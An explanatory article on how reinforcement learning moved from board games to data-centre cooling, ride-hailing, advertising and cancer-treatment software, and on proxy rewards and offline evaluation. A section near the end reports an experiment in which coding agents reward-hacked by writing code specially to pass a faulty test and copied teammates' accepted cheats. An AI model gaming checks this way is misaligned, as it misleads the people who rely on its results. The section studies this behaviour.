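# AI from Board Games to Finance, Medicine and Industrial Robots: Reliability, Assurance and Oversight

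## What made chess, backgammon and Go good places to test AI?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that measures how well it did, and over many attempts learns which actions bring the highest numbers. Its best-known successes came in board games, first backgammon in the 1990s, then Go and chess between 2015 and 2017. Researchers and companies have since applied the same ideas, along with other kinds of AI, to finance, medicine and industrial robots. Unlike a lost game of chess, a bad trade, a wrong dose or a misjudged movement of a robot arm can cause harm, so people in those fields have to ask how reliable a system is, what evidence would show that it is safe enough, and whether anyone can catch its errors. The answers depend a good deal on what developers could assume when they built the game programs.

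### Some basic terms

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) explains the difference between a program that learns from a teacher and one that learns from results. In supervised learning, every example comes with the correct answer, such as a backgammon position with the move an expert chose. In reinforcement learning, the program gets only a reward, the number that training is meant to maximise. In a board game, the reward usually arrives once, at the end. A player who loses on move 60 may have gone wrong on move 12, but the final score doesn't show which move was the mistake. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

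A program's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. In the learning programs described below, the policy rests on a neural network, a large formula whose internal numbers, called weights, training gradually adjusts. In self-play, a program improves by playing against copies of itself. A simulator is a program that imitates the environment so that a system can practise without real consequences. A simulator for a board game needs little more than the rules.

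### Deep Blue: search with a hand-built evaluation

The classic chess programs did almost no learning. They combined a search function, which looks ahead, with an evaluation function, which gives each position a numeric score (Plaat, 2026, *Learning to Play*). Alan Turing proposed this design in a 1952 paper, and Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, still used it.

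Minimax search lists the program's legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then the program's answers to those, and so on, as deep as time allows. It scores the positions at the end of each line and works backwards, assuming that each side will pick the move that is best for itself. Alpha-beta pruning shortens the search by dropping a line of play once the program can prove that the line will not affect its choice.

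No machine can search chess to the end. If a player has about b legal moves per turn and a game lasts d turns, there are roughly b^d possible games. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) puts b at about 35 and d at about 80 for chess, which gives a number with more than 120 digits. The evaluation function therefore has to replace the part of the game that the search cannot reach, and in Deep Blue's day people built it by hand. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the evaluation function in Stockfish, a champion chess program of 2016 with a design very similar to Deep Blue's. Stockfish turns a position into handcrafted features, such as the value of the pieces, the pawn structure and the safety of the king, then multiplies each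 feature by a weight and adds up the results.

Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second on purpose-built chips, and won its six-game match with two wins, one loss and three draws. Six games are too few to rank two players that strong, but the match showed that fast search plus a modest amount of expert knowledge could reach the top of human chess. That knowledge applied only to chess, so another game would have needed another team of experts.

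### TD-Gammon: learning from self-play

Deep search works badly in backgammon because of the dice. Each turn has 21 possible rolls and about 20 legal moves per roll, so the tree branches more than 400 ways at every step, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. A good program therefore depends more on evaluating positions well than on searching deeply. Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, first built Neurogammon, which learned to evaluate positions through supervised learning from expert games, and then TD-Gammon, which learned by playing against itself.

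The method is temporal-difference learning, and a small example shows the idea. Suppose the program values a position at 0.50, an even chance that White will win. One move later it values the new position at 0.60. Nobody has won yet, but the later estimate is closer to the outcome, so the program shifts the earlier one towards it. The learning rate, a small constant, sets the size of the shift. With a rate of 0.1, which Tesauro, in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, also used for backgammon, the update is:

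new value = 0.50 + 0.1 × (0.60 − 0.50) = 0.51

At the end of the game, the result replaces the next estimate. If White wins straight from the position valued at 0.60, the result counts as 1, and that value rises to 0.60 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.64. The next time the program passes through the same two positions, it will compare the earlier one's value with 0.64. The method handles credit assignment by spreading the effect of a win backwards in this way through the positions that led to it.

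The example assumes a table with one stored value per position. Backgammon has more than 10^20 positions, too many for any table, so TD-Gammon used a neural network and applied the correction to its weights:

change in weights = α (Y[t+1] − Y[t]) × Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y[k], summed over k = 1 to t

Here α is the learning rate, Y[t] is the network's estimate at step t, and ∇Y[k] measures how much the estimate at step k would change with a small change in each weight. The parameter λ controls how much of the correction also applies to earlier positions in the same update. Tesauro set λ to 0.7. With that value, the position just before the one valued at 0.50 in the table version would rise by 0.007 in the same update. Because many positions share the same weights, correcting one estimate also changes the estimates for similar positions, so the network can evaluate positions that never came up in training.

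Tesauro did not expect much from the experiment. The first networks played at random, won about 1% of games against Gammontool, a commercial program, and took hundreds or thousands of moves to finish a game that people finish in 50 or 60. After training, the best self-taught network won 66.2% of games against Gammontool. A network with the same inputs that had learned from more than 15,000 expert positions won 59.4%, and it lost to the self-taught network by 55% to 45% over 10,000 games. Tesauro suggests this may be because a program that imitates experts can steer into situations it cannot handle, while one that learns from its own play at least gets practice in the situations its play creates.

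Human knowledge still helped. When Tesauro added Neurogammon's handcrafted features to TD-Gammon's inputs, the program became much stronger, and every version from 1.0 on had them. Against leading players, TD-Gammon lost 13 points over 51 games in 1991 and 7 points over 38 games in 1992. Version 2.1, after about 1.5 million games of self-play, lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point over 40 games. In 1998 a later version lost to the world champion Malcolm Davis by eight points over 100 games, probably because of one bad decision about doubling, the right to offer to raise the stakes. The training described in Tesauro's 1995 article did not cover doubling, and Tesauro added a formula for it afterwards.

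Experts also learned from TD-Gammon. For about 30 years they had answered certain opening rolls with a bold move called slotting. The program's analysis favoured a quieter move, and by 1995 slotting had almost vanished from tournaments. Its estimates ranked moves well but were much less accurate as forecasts. They were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which is a large error at master level. Tesauro explains that the candidate moves in a position lead to similar positions, so their errors are also similar and mostly cancel when the moves are compared.

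### AlphaGo and AlphaZero: learned networks inside a search

Both approaches failed at Go for years. A game has about 250 legal moves per turn and lasts about 150 turns, so the number of possible games has some 360 digits. Nobody had written a good evaluation function by hand, either. In 2006 researchers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which samples lines of play instead of trying them all, and it brought programs to strong amateur level. AlphaGo, from the company DeepMind, added neural networks to guide the search and evaluate positions.

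Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo in three stages. They first used supervised learning to train a policy network to predict strong human players' moves in 30 million positions from an online Go server. It predicted the move correctly 57% of the time. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, until it beat the original in more than 80% of games. Finally, the team trained a value network to predict the winner from a position. When trained on complete human games, this network memorised the results, because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same outcome. The team solved this by training it on 30 million new positions, each from a different game of self-play.

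During a match, AlphaGo's search kept a running average of how well each move had turned out and added a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the probability the policy network gave the move and N is the number of times the search had already tried it. For a move with P = 0.4, this ratio fell from 0.4 to 0.1 after three tries. The search therefore tried promising moves early and dropped them if the results were poor. To judge a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game. The policy network trained on human moves worked better in the search than the stronger self-play version, presumably because people consider a wider range of good moves.

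AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1 in March 2016. Plaat recalls that experts had thought such a result was at least ten years away.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the next version, AlphaGo Zero, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. It started from random play and used no human games. During training, the search usually found better moves than the network did alone, so the network learned to match the search's choices and to predict the winner. The improved network then made the next search stronger. After 4.9 million training games in about three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A similar network that the team trained on human games predicted expert moves better but played worse.

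AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It lost none of its 100 games against the chess program Stockfish, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. It lost eight of 100 games to the shogi champion program Elmo. Silver and colleagues gave it no knowledge except the rules, but these were enough to determine exactly which position follows any move during the search and to score every finished game without error. The practice also took a lot of computing power, with 5,000 specialised processors generating games.

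The team used the same algorithm for all three games but trained a separate network for each, and a network trained for chess had no skill at Go. Much of today's AI instead starts from a foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by taking actions itself, though older literature uses the word for any reinforcement learner, including TD-Gammon.

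### What the games supplied

These programs differ a great deal inside, but they all worked under the same favourable conditions.

- The rules are fixed. A program that has learned chess will meet the same chess next year.
- The simulator is perfect. A game on a computer follows exactly the rules of a game on a wooden board, so whatever works in practice is legal and has the same effect in a match.
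- The score is exact. Nobody disputes who won, and the number that training maximises is the one the players care about.
- Practice is unlimited. AlphaGo Zero's three days of training come to about 19 finished games a second.
- Failure is harmless. TD-Gammon and AlphaZero both began with random moves and lost countless games at no cost beyond electricity and time.

Backgammon relaxes the conditions slightly because players cannot know the next roll, but the game can still be simulated perfectly, since the odds of every roll are known. The dice make results noisier. A weaker player can win a short match, so it takes many games to tell two good players apart. But the dice also helped with training. Tesauro points out that random rolls push the program into varied positions and bring even aimless games to an end. In a game without chance, self-play can settle into a narrow set of positions and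 produce a bad strategy that looks sound only against itself. This problem reappeared years later, when researchers found weaknesses in superhuman Go programs. AlphaZero's designers added random noise to its move choices to keep it exploring.

Poker adds hidden information. Because players cannot see each other's cards, a program cannot simply search forward from the true position. It has to weigh all the hands an opponent might hold and avoid giving away its own. Plaat still counts poker among the games in which self-play brought breakthroughs, along with StarCraft, a video game that also hides part of the state. Both games have fixed rules and an exact score, and a program can play as many practice games as it needs. Chance and hidden information made learning harder but did not prevent it, which suggests that the simulator and the score mattered more.

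Other researchers doubted that success in games would carry over to other problems. Hsu (2020), in *AI and Play, Part 2*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, objected that reinforcement learning is too inefficient to produce human-level intelligence, because people cannot speed up time as a computer can. Hsu adds that real life does not always have a winner and a loser, which makes it harder to say what the score should be.

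In 1995, Tesauro listed robot control and financial trading as possible uses for temporal-difference learning, but warned that both might lack a full simulator. A robot has to learn how its motor commands turn into movement, and a trading program may have only a fixed set of past prices to learn from. Tesauro advised starting with tasks in which a computer can simulate most or all of the environment, such as planning a robot's path.

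## How did game-playing methods reach business use?

The best-known reuse of TD-Gammon was in another game, not in either of the fields Tesauro had suggested. IBM and DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, then tried to move from games to practical problems, and both had to rebuild most of their systems. The idea of estimating how good each situation is and choosing the action that leads to the best one spread much further than any of the programs.

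### Watson on Jeopardy!

In 2011 IBM's Watson beat two champions of Jeopardy!, an American television quiz. Watson had to interpret clues in everyday English and find the answers in a large store of text, so Deep Blue's chess search was no help. According to IEEE Spectrum's *IBM's Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday*, AI experts thought the win even more extraordinary than Deep Blue's. Barto, Thomas and Sutton, in *Some Recent Applications of Reinforcement Learning*, regard the question answering as the main technical achievement. Watson used TD-Gammon's method for a smaller task, deciding how much to bet.

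A Jeopardy! board has 30 squares with hidden clues, and one or two of them are Daily Doubles. A contestant who picks one must bet before seeing the clue, and then wins or loses that amount. Tesauro and other IBM researchers used temporal-difference learning to train a neural network, V, that estimated Watson's chance of winning from any stage of the game. A second estimate, p, gave the probability that Watson would answer correctly, judging by its record on earlier clues in the category. Together they give the value of a bet:

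value of a bet = p × V(after winning it) + (1 − p) × V(after losing it)

In an invented example, Watson has $10,000 and can bet $5,000 or $1,000. Its chance of winning the game would be 0.80 with $15,000, 0.68 with $11,000, 0.60 with $9,000 and 0.45 with $5,000. If p, its chance of answering correctly, is 0.7, the $5,000 bet gives it a 0.695 chance of winning the game and the $1,000 bet 0.656, so it should bet $5,000. If p is 0.5, the chances are 0.625 and 0.640, so it should bet $1,000.

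Watson was going to face people, so the team trained V against simulated human contestants instead of through self-play, which would have prepared it for the wrong opponents. They built the contestants from the statistics of past games, using an archive with nearly 300,000 clues, and ran millions of training games. Because Jeopardy! had fixed rules and an exact score, the simulator mainly had to estimate how the human players would behave. The researchers reported that Watson's bets were more precise than people can manage during a live game.

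### Watson for Oncology

In 2012 IBM agreed with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, to develop a Watson product that would recommend cancer treatments. The health news site STAT investigated the product in 2017, in an article that also appeared in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. STAT's reporters watched a training session on bladder cancer, in which three specialists working with IBM engineers decided which treatments Watson should show in green (recommended), orange (an alternative) or red (not recommended) for each kind of patient. For patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy, the doctors had little evidence for any option, but they still had to pick a colour.

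Watson also searched the medical literature and displayed relevant papers beside its advice, but the advice came from the doctors' choices. Training did not take into account whether patients lived longer. The product therefore resembled Neurogammon, the backgammon program that imitated experts, more than TD-Gammon, which learned from results. Tesauro could test Neurogammon by playing it against other programs and counting the wins, but Watson for Oncology had no comparable score.

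A year later, STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) added details from leaked IBM slides. Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health, had presented the slides in June and July 2017. The training cases were "synthetic", meaning the hospital's doctors had made up the patients. There were 635 cases for lung cancer but only 106 for ovarian cancer, and one or two doctors trained the system for each cancer type. According to Norden's presentation, nobody had consulted statisticians about the numbers.

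Memorial Sloan Kettering defended the use of invented cases. It told STAT that developers had begun with historical patients in 2014, but that old records do not reflect the newest standards of care and contain fewer treatment options. This is a fair point, because guidelines can change quickly. The hospital's lead trainer recalled that those for a whole group of lung cancer patients had recently changed within a week. But someone has to check that the invented patients resemble real ones, and Jonathan Chen, a Stanford researcher, told STAT he would want to see that validation.

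According to the slides, IBM's medical specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one example, Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man who had lung cancer and severe bleeding, although bevacizumab carries a warning about fatal haemorrhage. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed this case came from system testing and did not involve a real patient. STAT found no mention of harm to patients in the documents.

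IBM said the report was neither accurate nor timely (Morris, 2018, *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*). It said that Watson for Oncology by then covered 13 cancers, and that 230 hospitals used its oncology and genomics products, which had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients. IBM had also released 11 software updates in a year, some of which added national treatment guidelines. The updates may well have fixed some of the errors, but the other figures only measure how widely hospitals used the products.

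IBM and its customers most often reported Watson's agreement with doctors as the gain. According to results collected by Science-Based Medicine, a blog by clinicians and scientists, Watson agreed with specialists in Bangalore on 96% of lung cancer cases, but with those at a South Korean hospital on only 43% of stomach cancer cases, which IBM attributed to different national guidelines. A Danish hospital found about 33% agreement and dropped the project. These figures measure only how well Watson reproduced existing practice, and they don't show whether Watson or the local doctors were right when they disagreed. Norden also conceded in the slides that the design of these studies made negative findings unlikely.

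MD Anderson, a cancer centre in Texas, spent about $62 million on a separate Watson project before shelving it. Lynda Chin, who led the project, told STAT that medical records were much harder for a machine to read than anyone had expected, and that even 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few to show which subgroups respond to which treatment. By 2018 more than a dozen partners and clients had stopped or cut back their Watson oncology projects, according to the trade magazine MM+M. IBM sold most of Watson Health's data and software business in 2022.

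### Cooling Google's data centres

Google had been applying machine learning to its data centres for about two years when DeepMind's researchers joined the work in 2016, the year AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes how the team trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors to predict power usage effectiveness, the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could rule out settings that would break the operating limits. The system used these learned predictions in place of a game's simulator, and the article describes no self-play or tree search.

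In a test at one live data centre, the system's recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. This reduced the overhead, which is all the energy used by anything other than the computers, by 15%. For example, a 15% cut in overhead would lower a building's power usage effectiveness from 1.20 to 1.17 and save 2.5% of its total energy. Evans and Gao published a graph of a typical day that shows the ratio dropping when the operators switch the recommendations on and rising when they switch them off.

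By 2018 the system controlled the cooling directly. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that it chose new settings every five minutes and discarded any action it rated as uncertain. The local control system checked each instruction against its own limits, and operators could take over at any time. The improvement grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months. It was measured against the sites' own past performance, so changes in weather or equipment may account for part of the gain.

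*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) provides better evidence from two other sites, a university and a mixed-use commercial building. At each site, the learned system and a rule-based controller from Trane, a building management company, ran on alternate days for three months. The researchers compared only hours with similar temperatures and cooling loads. The learned system used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, even though Trane had tuned its controller beforehand.

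Without a simulator, the system had to learn on the working plant, which produced only about 300 data points a day. Past records were of limited use because the old controller followed fixed rules and so made many of the same choices. Networks trained on its data learned to predict energy use without using the controller's actions. The team wrote tests to catch this, based on what engineers knew should happen when a setting changed.

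To choose an action, the system sampled about 100,000 permitted combinations of settings and asked a group of networks to predict the energy use of each. It dropped those likely to break a limit. Usually it then picked the action with the lowest value of

average prediction + α × disagreement between the networks

where α sets how cautious the system is. With α = 1, an action with a prediction of 500 and a disagreement of 10 scores 510, and beats one with 490 and 40, which scores 530. Now and then the system reversed the sign in order to try uncertain actions and learn from them. It did not use temporal-difference learning. Luo and colleagues trained the networks on the energy the plant actually used over a fixed period after each action, partly because building managers found this easier to understand.

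Little of the Google system came from AlphaGo, and people still disagree about whether to call the system reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues describe its core algorithm as similar to their own, which they class as reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) does not count the system as a confirmed case.

### Chip layout

Designing a chip resembles a board game much more closely. The designer must place large components, such as blocks of memory, so that the wires between them are short and not too crowded. In *A Graph Placement Methodology for Fast Chip Design* (2021), Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google trained a policy network to place the components one at a time. It received a reward at the end, which was higher for layouts with less wire, less congestion and lower density. The reward was based on quick estimates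 of these measures, because commercial design software takes far too long to fully evaluate every practice layout. After training on earlier chip designs, the program could lay out a new one in under six hours, and the team reported that the results matched or beat those of human experts. Google used the method for its own AI processors.

Other specialists disputed the gain. Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and reported in 2023 that commercial software and simulated annealing, an older technique that improves a layout through random changes, usually did better. Goldie, Mirhoseini and their Google colleague Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the San Diego team had skipped the training on earlier designs, used much less computing power and stopped too soon. Google's continued use of the method shows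 that its layouts are good enough to manufacture, but not that the older techniques would have done worse with the same time and computing power. The dispute is more about efficiency than safety because, as Rawat notes, these layouts go through the same checks as any other hardware design.

### Advertising and ride-hailing

Li (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Practice*, lists other companies that had put reinforcement learning into production, including Microsoft for personalised content, Meta for notifications and DiDi for matching passengers with drivers. DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, is a close relative of TD-Gammon. Its system keeps a table of how much a driver in each place can expect to earn during the rest of the day, and corrects it after every trip. Leaving out cancellations, the update is:

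new value of start = old value + α × (fare + γ × value of destination − old value)

This is Tesauro's rule with a fare added and a discount, γ, that makes later income count a little less. If a place is worth 100, and a trip from there pays 20 and ends somewhere worth 90, then with α = 0.1 and no discount, the value of the starting place rises to 101. A conventional matching program then uses these values, along with fares and pickup distances, to assign drivers every two seconds. In a two-week test across five cities, with the old and new systems alternating every three hours, drivers' income rose by 1.3% overall but fell slightly in one of the smaller cities.

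Meta used reinforcement learning in a similarly limited way, to tune about two dozen numbers in an existing formula that bids for advertising space. Rawat reports that a poorly trained bidder could lose millions of dollars within hours, so the company did not train one by trial and error in live auctions. Instead, it varied the old formula's bids by a standard deviation of 5% and used the records for training. Even this variation reduced performance by about half a percent during the two weeks of data collection. In two live tests, each covering about 50 billion ad displays, the tuned formula improved Meta's performance measure by 0.17% and 0.16%.

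Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, reported larger gains from a bidding system trained in a simulator that replayed old auctions. With ten advertisers who did not compete for the same keywords, purchases per unit of advertising cost rose by 35%. With a thousand competing advertisers, the gain was only 6%, because the bidders drove up each other's costs. The engineers then rewarded each bidder for the others' sales as well as its own, and the gain rose to 13%.

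### Why most systems now in use have other origins

Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, find that deep reinforcement learning tends to succeed when the system can practise extensively, on the real task or in a faithful simulator, and the task does not change much afterwards. A program that beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo met both conditions. Hospitals and banks seldom meet either, but they have large archives of scans with diagnoses and of payments that turned out to be fraudulent. Supervised learning can use these records without trying anything on a patient or a customer. For this reason, most of the specialised systems in use in 2025 and 2026 are supervised predictors that leave the choice of action to a person or a fixed rule. A few projects, such as the AI Clinician for sepsis, have tried to learn from old records which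 action to take.

Much of the rest runs on foundation models. The most common kind, the language model, first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, which is not a game-playing method either. Developers then apply reinforcement learning. At first they used it to adjust models towards the answers human raters preferred. More recently, they have used it to train models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics questions with a known result or programs that must pass a set of tests.

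The Chinese company DeepSeek described one version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model writes several answers to the same problem, and a simple program scores each one. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If two of eight answers are right and score 1, and the others score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Developers therefore have to choose problems of suitable difficulty for a language model, while a self-play program always has an opponent of about its own strength. In DeepSeek's experiment, accuracy on a demanding American mathematics competition rose from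 about 16% to more than 70%, without any worked solutions for the model to imitate.

This kind of training works because it provides the same conditions as a board game: unlimited practice, harmless failure and an exact score. A bank or hospital that uses such a model benefits indirectly from the training, but its own questions are often different from those the model practiced on. For example, nobody can score a cancer treatment plan as soon as a model writes it.

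### Two readings of the record

In 2017, some researchers saw AlphaGo as a source of general methods. Geoff Goodhill, a neuroscientist, argued in Robohub's *No more playing games* (2017) that its algorithms could soon suit controlled industrial settings, provided that a computer could simulate those settings accurately. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) reports that Ilya Sutskever, then research director at OpenAI, expected self-play and other ways of using very large amounts of computing power to become more important, and thought they might help to train dialogue systems. It also reports several sceptical views. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos called games "a very, very unusual thing", and the roboticist Chelsea Finn said that all the famous results came from worlds that a computer could simulate perfectly. She said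 a simulated robot arm could learn basic movements but not the details of touch needed to screw on a bottle cap.

Later events support Goodhill's argument, including its condition. DiDi's table of values and the training of language models both use ideas that researchers had tested in games, and each has either a steady supply of real outcomes or an automatic check. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's best-known scientific success, predicted the shapes of most proteins accurately in 2020. It learned mainly from structures that laboratories had already determined, with no self-play. Quanta Magazine mentioned protein folding as a problem that game methods might help to solve, since it too has known rules and far too many possibilities to search, but DeepMind's experience with large neural networks probably helped more than anything specific to Go.

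The sceptics were right on a separate point, that a win at a game does not show the value of a later product. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who had worked with the Watson team, told Quanta that Jeopardy! questions need little common sense and that a medical article is much harder to understand. Hospitals that bought Watson for Oncology because of the quiz show were relying on evidence about a different task. The cooling and dispatch systems got much less publicity, but their developers had compared them with the existing controllers at the same sites over the same weeks.

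## What can replace a game's score and simulator?

Google's cooling system and DiDi's dispatch system could learn while in use because a poor choice wasted only a little energy or a few minutes of a driver's time. Nobody can let a program try out drug doses on patients in the same way, and no simulator imitates a patient as exactly as a computer imitates a chessboard. Developers in such fields replace the score with a measurable quantity that usually goes along with what they want, and the simulator with records of what people did in the past, but both substitutes can make a bad system look good.

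### Nine challenges outside games

*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists nine problems that make reinforcement learning hard to use in products, from thermostats to self-driving cars. Most of the nine arise because these products lack something that a board game supplies.

| What a board game supplies | Challenges that arise without it |
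|---|---|
| Unlimited practice in a perfect simulator | Learning from fixed records of how someone else ran the system; learning on the real system from few samples |
| Harmless failure | Keeping within safety limits, during training as well as afterwards |
| An exact score | Rewards that nobody has fully specified, that combine several goals or that have to allow for risk |
| Fixed rules and a full view of the board | Conditions that change or that the system cannot observe |
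| A short list of legal moves that take effect at once, in a game that waits for the player | Very many possible readings and settings; delays before an action works or its result shows; decisions at the speed of the machine |
| Nobody who has to approve the moves | Operators who want to understand what the policy does and why |

One common way to handle safety is to state the limits separately from the reward. Training then looks for the policy π that solves

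maximise R(π), subject to C_k(π) ≤ V_k for every limit k

where R is the total reward, C_k measures how much the policy breaks limit k, and V_k is how much the operator will accept. For a cooling plant, R might be the energy saved and C the minutes a server room spends above its maximum temperature, with V set to zero. To learn what leads to a violation, a system needs examples, and a well-run plant has hardly any. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues add that operators often take their limits so much for granted that they never write them down.

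Hidden conditions, such as wear in a motor or dirt building up in a pipe, cause problems more slowly. If nobody measures them, the same command comes to have a different effect and the controller cannot detect the cause. A good average can also hide very poor results for a few users, so Dulac-Arnold and colleagues advise developers to look at the worst cases and to report results for each goal separately.

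Seven years later, systems still often lack the two conditions that Gazi and colleagues link with success: plenty of practice and a stable task. Their survey concentrates on systems that deal with people, such as phone apps that decide when to send a health reminder. An app cannot try thousands of reminders on one person, who may delete it after a few badly timed ones. Health technology also changes within a few years, which makes old data a poorer guide. The problems that remain from the 2019 list are fixed records, few samples and changing conditions. Gazi and colleagues chose these three for their importance in work with people, so the other six may also be unsolved.

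### When the score is a proxy

A proxy objective is a quantity that developers optimise because they cannot measure what they care about. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known example. American hospitals used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but they trained the algorithm to predict each patient's future health costs, which are easy to take from insurance records and are higher on average for sicker people.

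Black patients, however, cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had poorer access to care. The algorithm therefore gave them lower scores than equally sick White patients. Among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic enrolment, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Obermeyer's team calculated that correcting the gap would raise the proportion of enrolled patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. Testing how accurately the algorithm predicted costs would not have revealed the problem, because it did so about equally well for both groups. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer on a target that combined health with cost, the excess illness among Black patients at the same score fell by 84%.

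This was supervised learning with a single prediction per patient. A reinforcement learner can go wrong in more ways, because it can take a series of actions that raise the proxy without advancing the real goal. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* that a good reward is hard to write for medicine because the outcomes that matter are rare, come late and are hard to define exactly. They try to learn the reward from clinicians' notes, which may capture more than a table of measurements but also make the reward depend on how well clinicians keep them.

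In software, a set of tests can score a program automatically, but tests can contain mistakes, and AI agents that write code sometimes exploit them. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns a passing score through a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the faulty test, or break the instructions by writing code specially to pass it.

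In Vaid's 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, agents cheated far more often when they saw others get away with it. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated once the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Agents also cheated more without a teammate's example: 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 who had an empty record and weren't told this. Checking the work helped less than honest warnings did. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing cheats in the record, nearly all marked as rejected. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two.

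Vaid designed every problem so that honest code would fail and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the 94% does not estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary work. Results also differed between models, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Still, the experiments used released models whose weights did not change, and every agent's instructions included the rule against cheating. One error in an automatic check was enough to lead agents to break that rule. All of Vaid's tasks were programming, so nobody knows yet whether agents that process loan files or medical notes would also copy an accepted shortcut.

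### Learning from past records

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of records, without letting the system act. A hospital's records might contain each patient's condition every few hours, the doses the doctors chose, and whether the patient survived. Developers can count how often each treatment led from one condition to another and use the counts as a simulator. Makers of industrial robots can build simulators from the laws of physics, but a patient simulator usually has to come from data. *Medical world models* (2026), a review of such simulators, says they reduce the need for unsafe experiments but can amplify bias if they are wrong, because records reflect the habits of particular doctors and hospitals.

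The main thing missing from the records is what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Lenders, similarly, never see whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

How developers fill this gap can decide which policy looks best. ICU-Sepsis is a public test environment built from the records of intensive care patients. For many conditions, it has no usable data on some treatments because doctors almost never chose them. By default, ICU-Sepsis assumes such a treatment works like the average of the treatments doctors did use. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026) reports that under this rule a policy that picks treatments at random scores 0.780, practically the same as the doctors' 0.782. With the same patient records but a rule that ends the simulated stay when a policy picks a treatment without usable data, the random policy scores 0.008 and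 the doctors 0.416.

Off-policy evaluation estimates from old records how a new policy would perform. The basic method, importance sampling, uses the patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy recommends and gives them extra weight to make up for the rest. Suppose doctors gave a drug to 20 of 100 similar patients, 15 of those 20 survived, and the new policy would give the drug to everyone. Each treated patient gets a weight of 1 / 0.2 = 5 and each untreated patient a weight of 0. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the estimate is 15 × 5 / 100 = 0.75, which is the survival rate among the treated.

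That estimate is sound only if the treated and untreated patients were alike. If the doctors chose the sickest 20 for reasons that do not appear in the records, the drug will look worse than it is. Statisticians call a factor that influences both treatment and outcome a confounder. No calculation on the records can prove that they include every confounder.

Most treatment involves a series of decisions, which makes the method much more demanding. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the general formula:

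estimated value = (1/N) × Σ w_n R_n, summed over all N patients

w_n = product over all steps t of π_e(a_t | s_t) / π_b(a_t | s_t)

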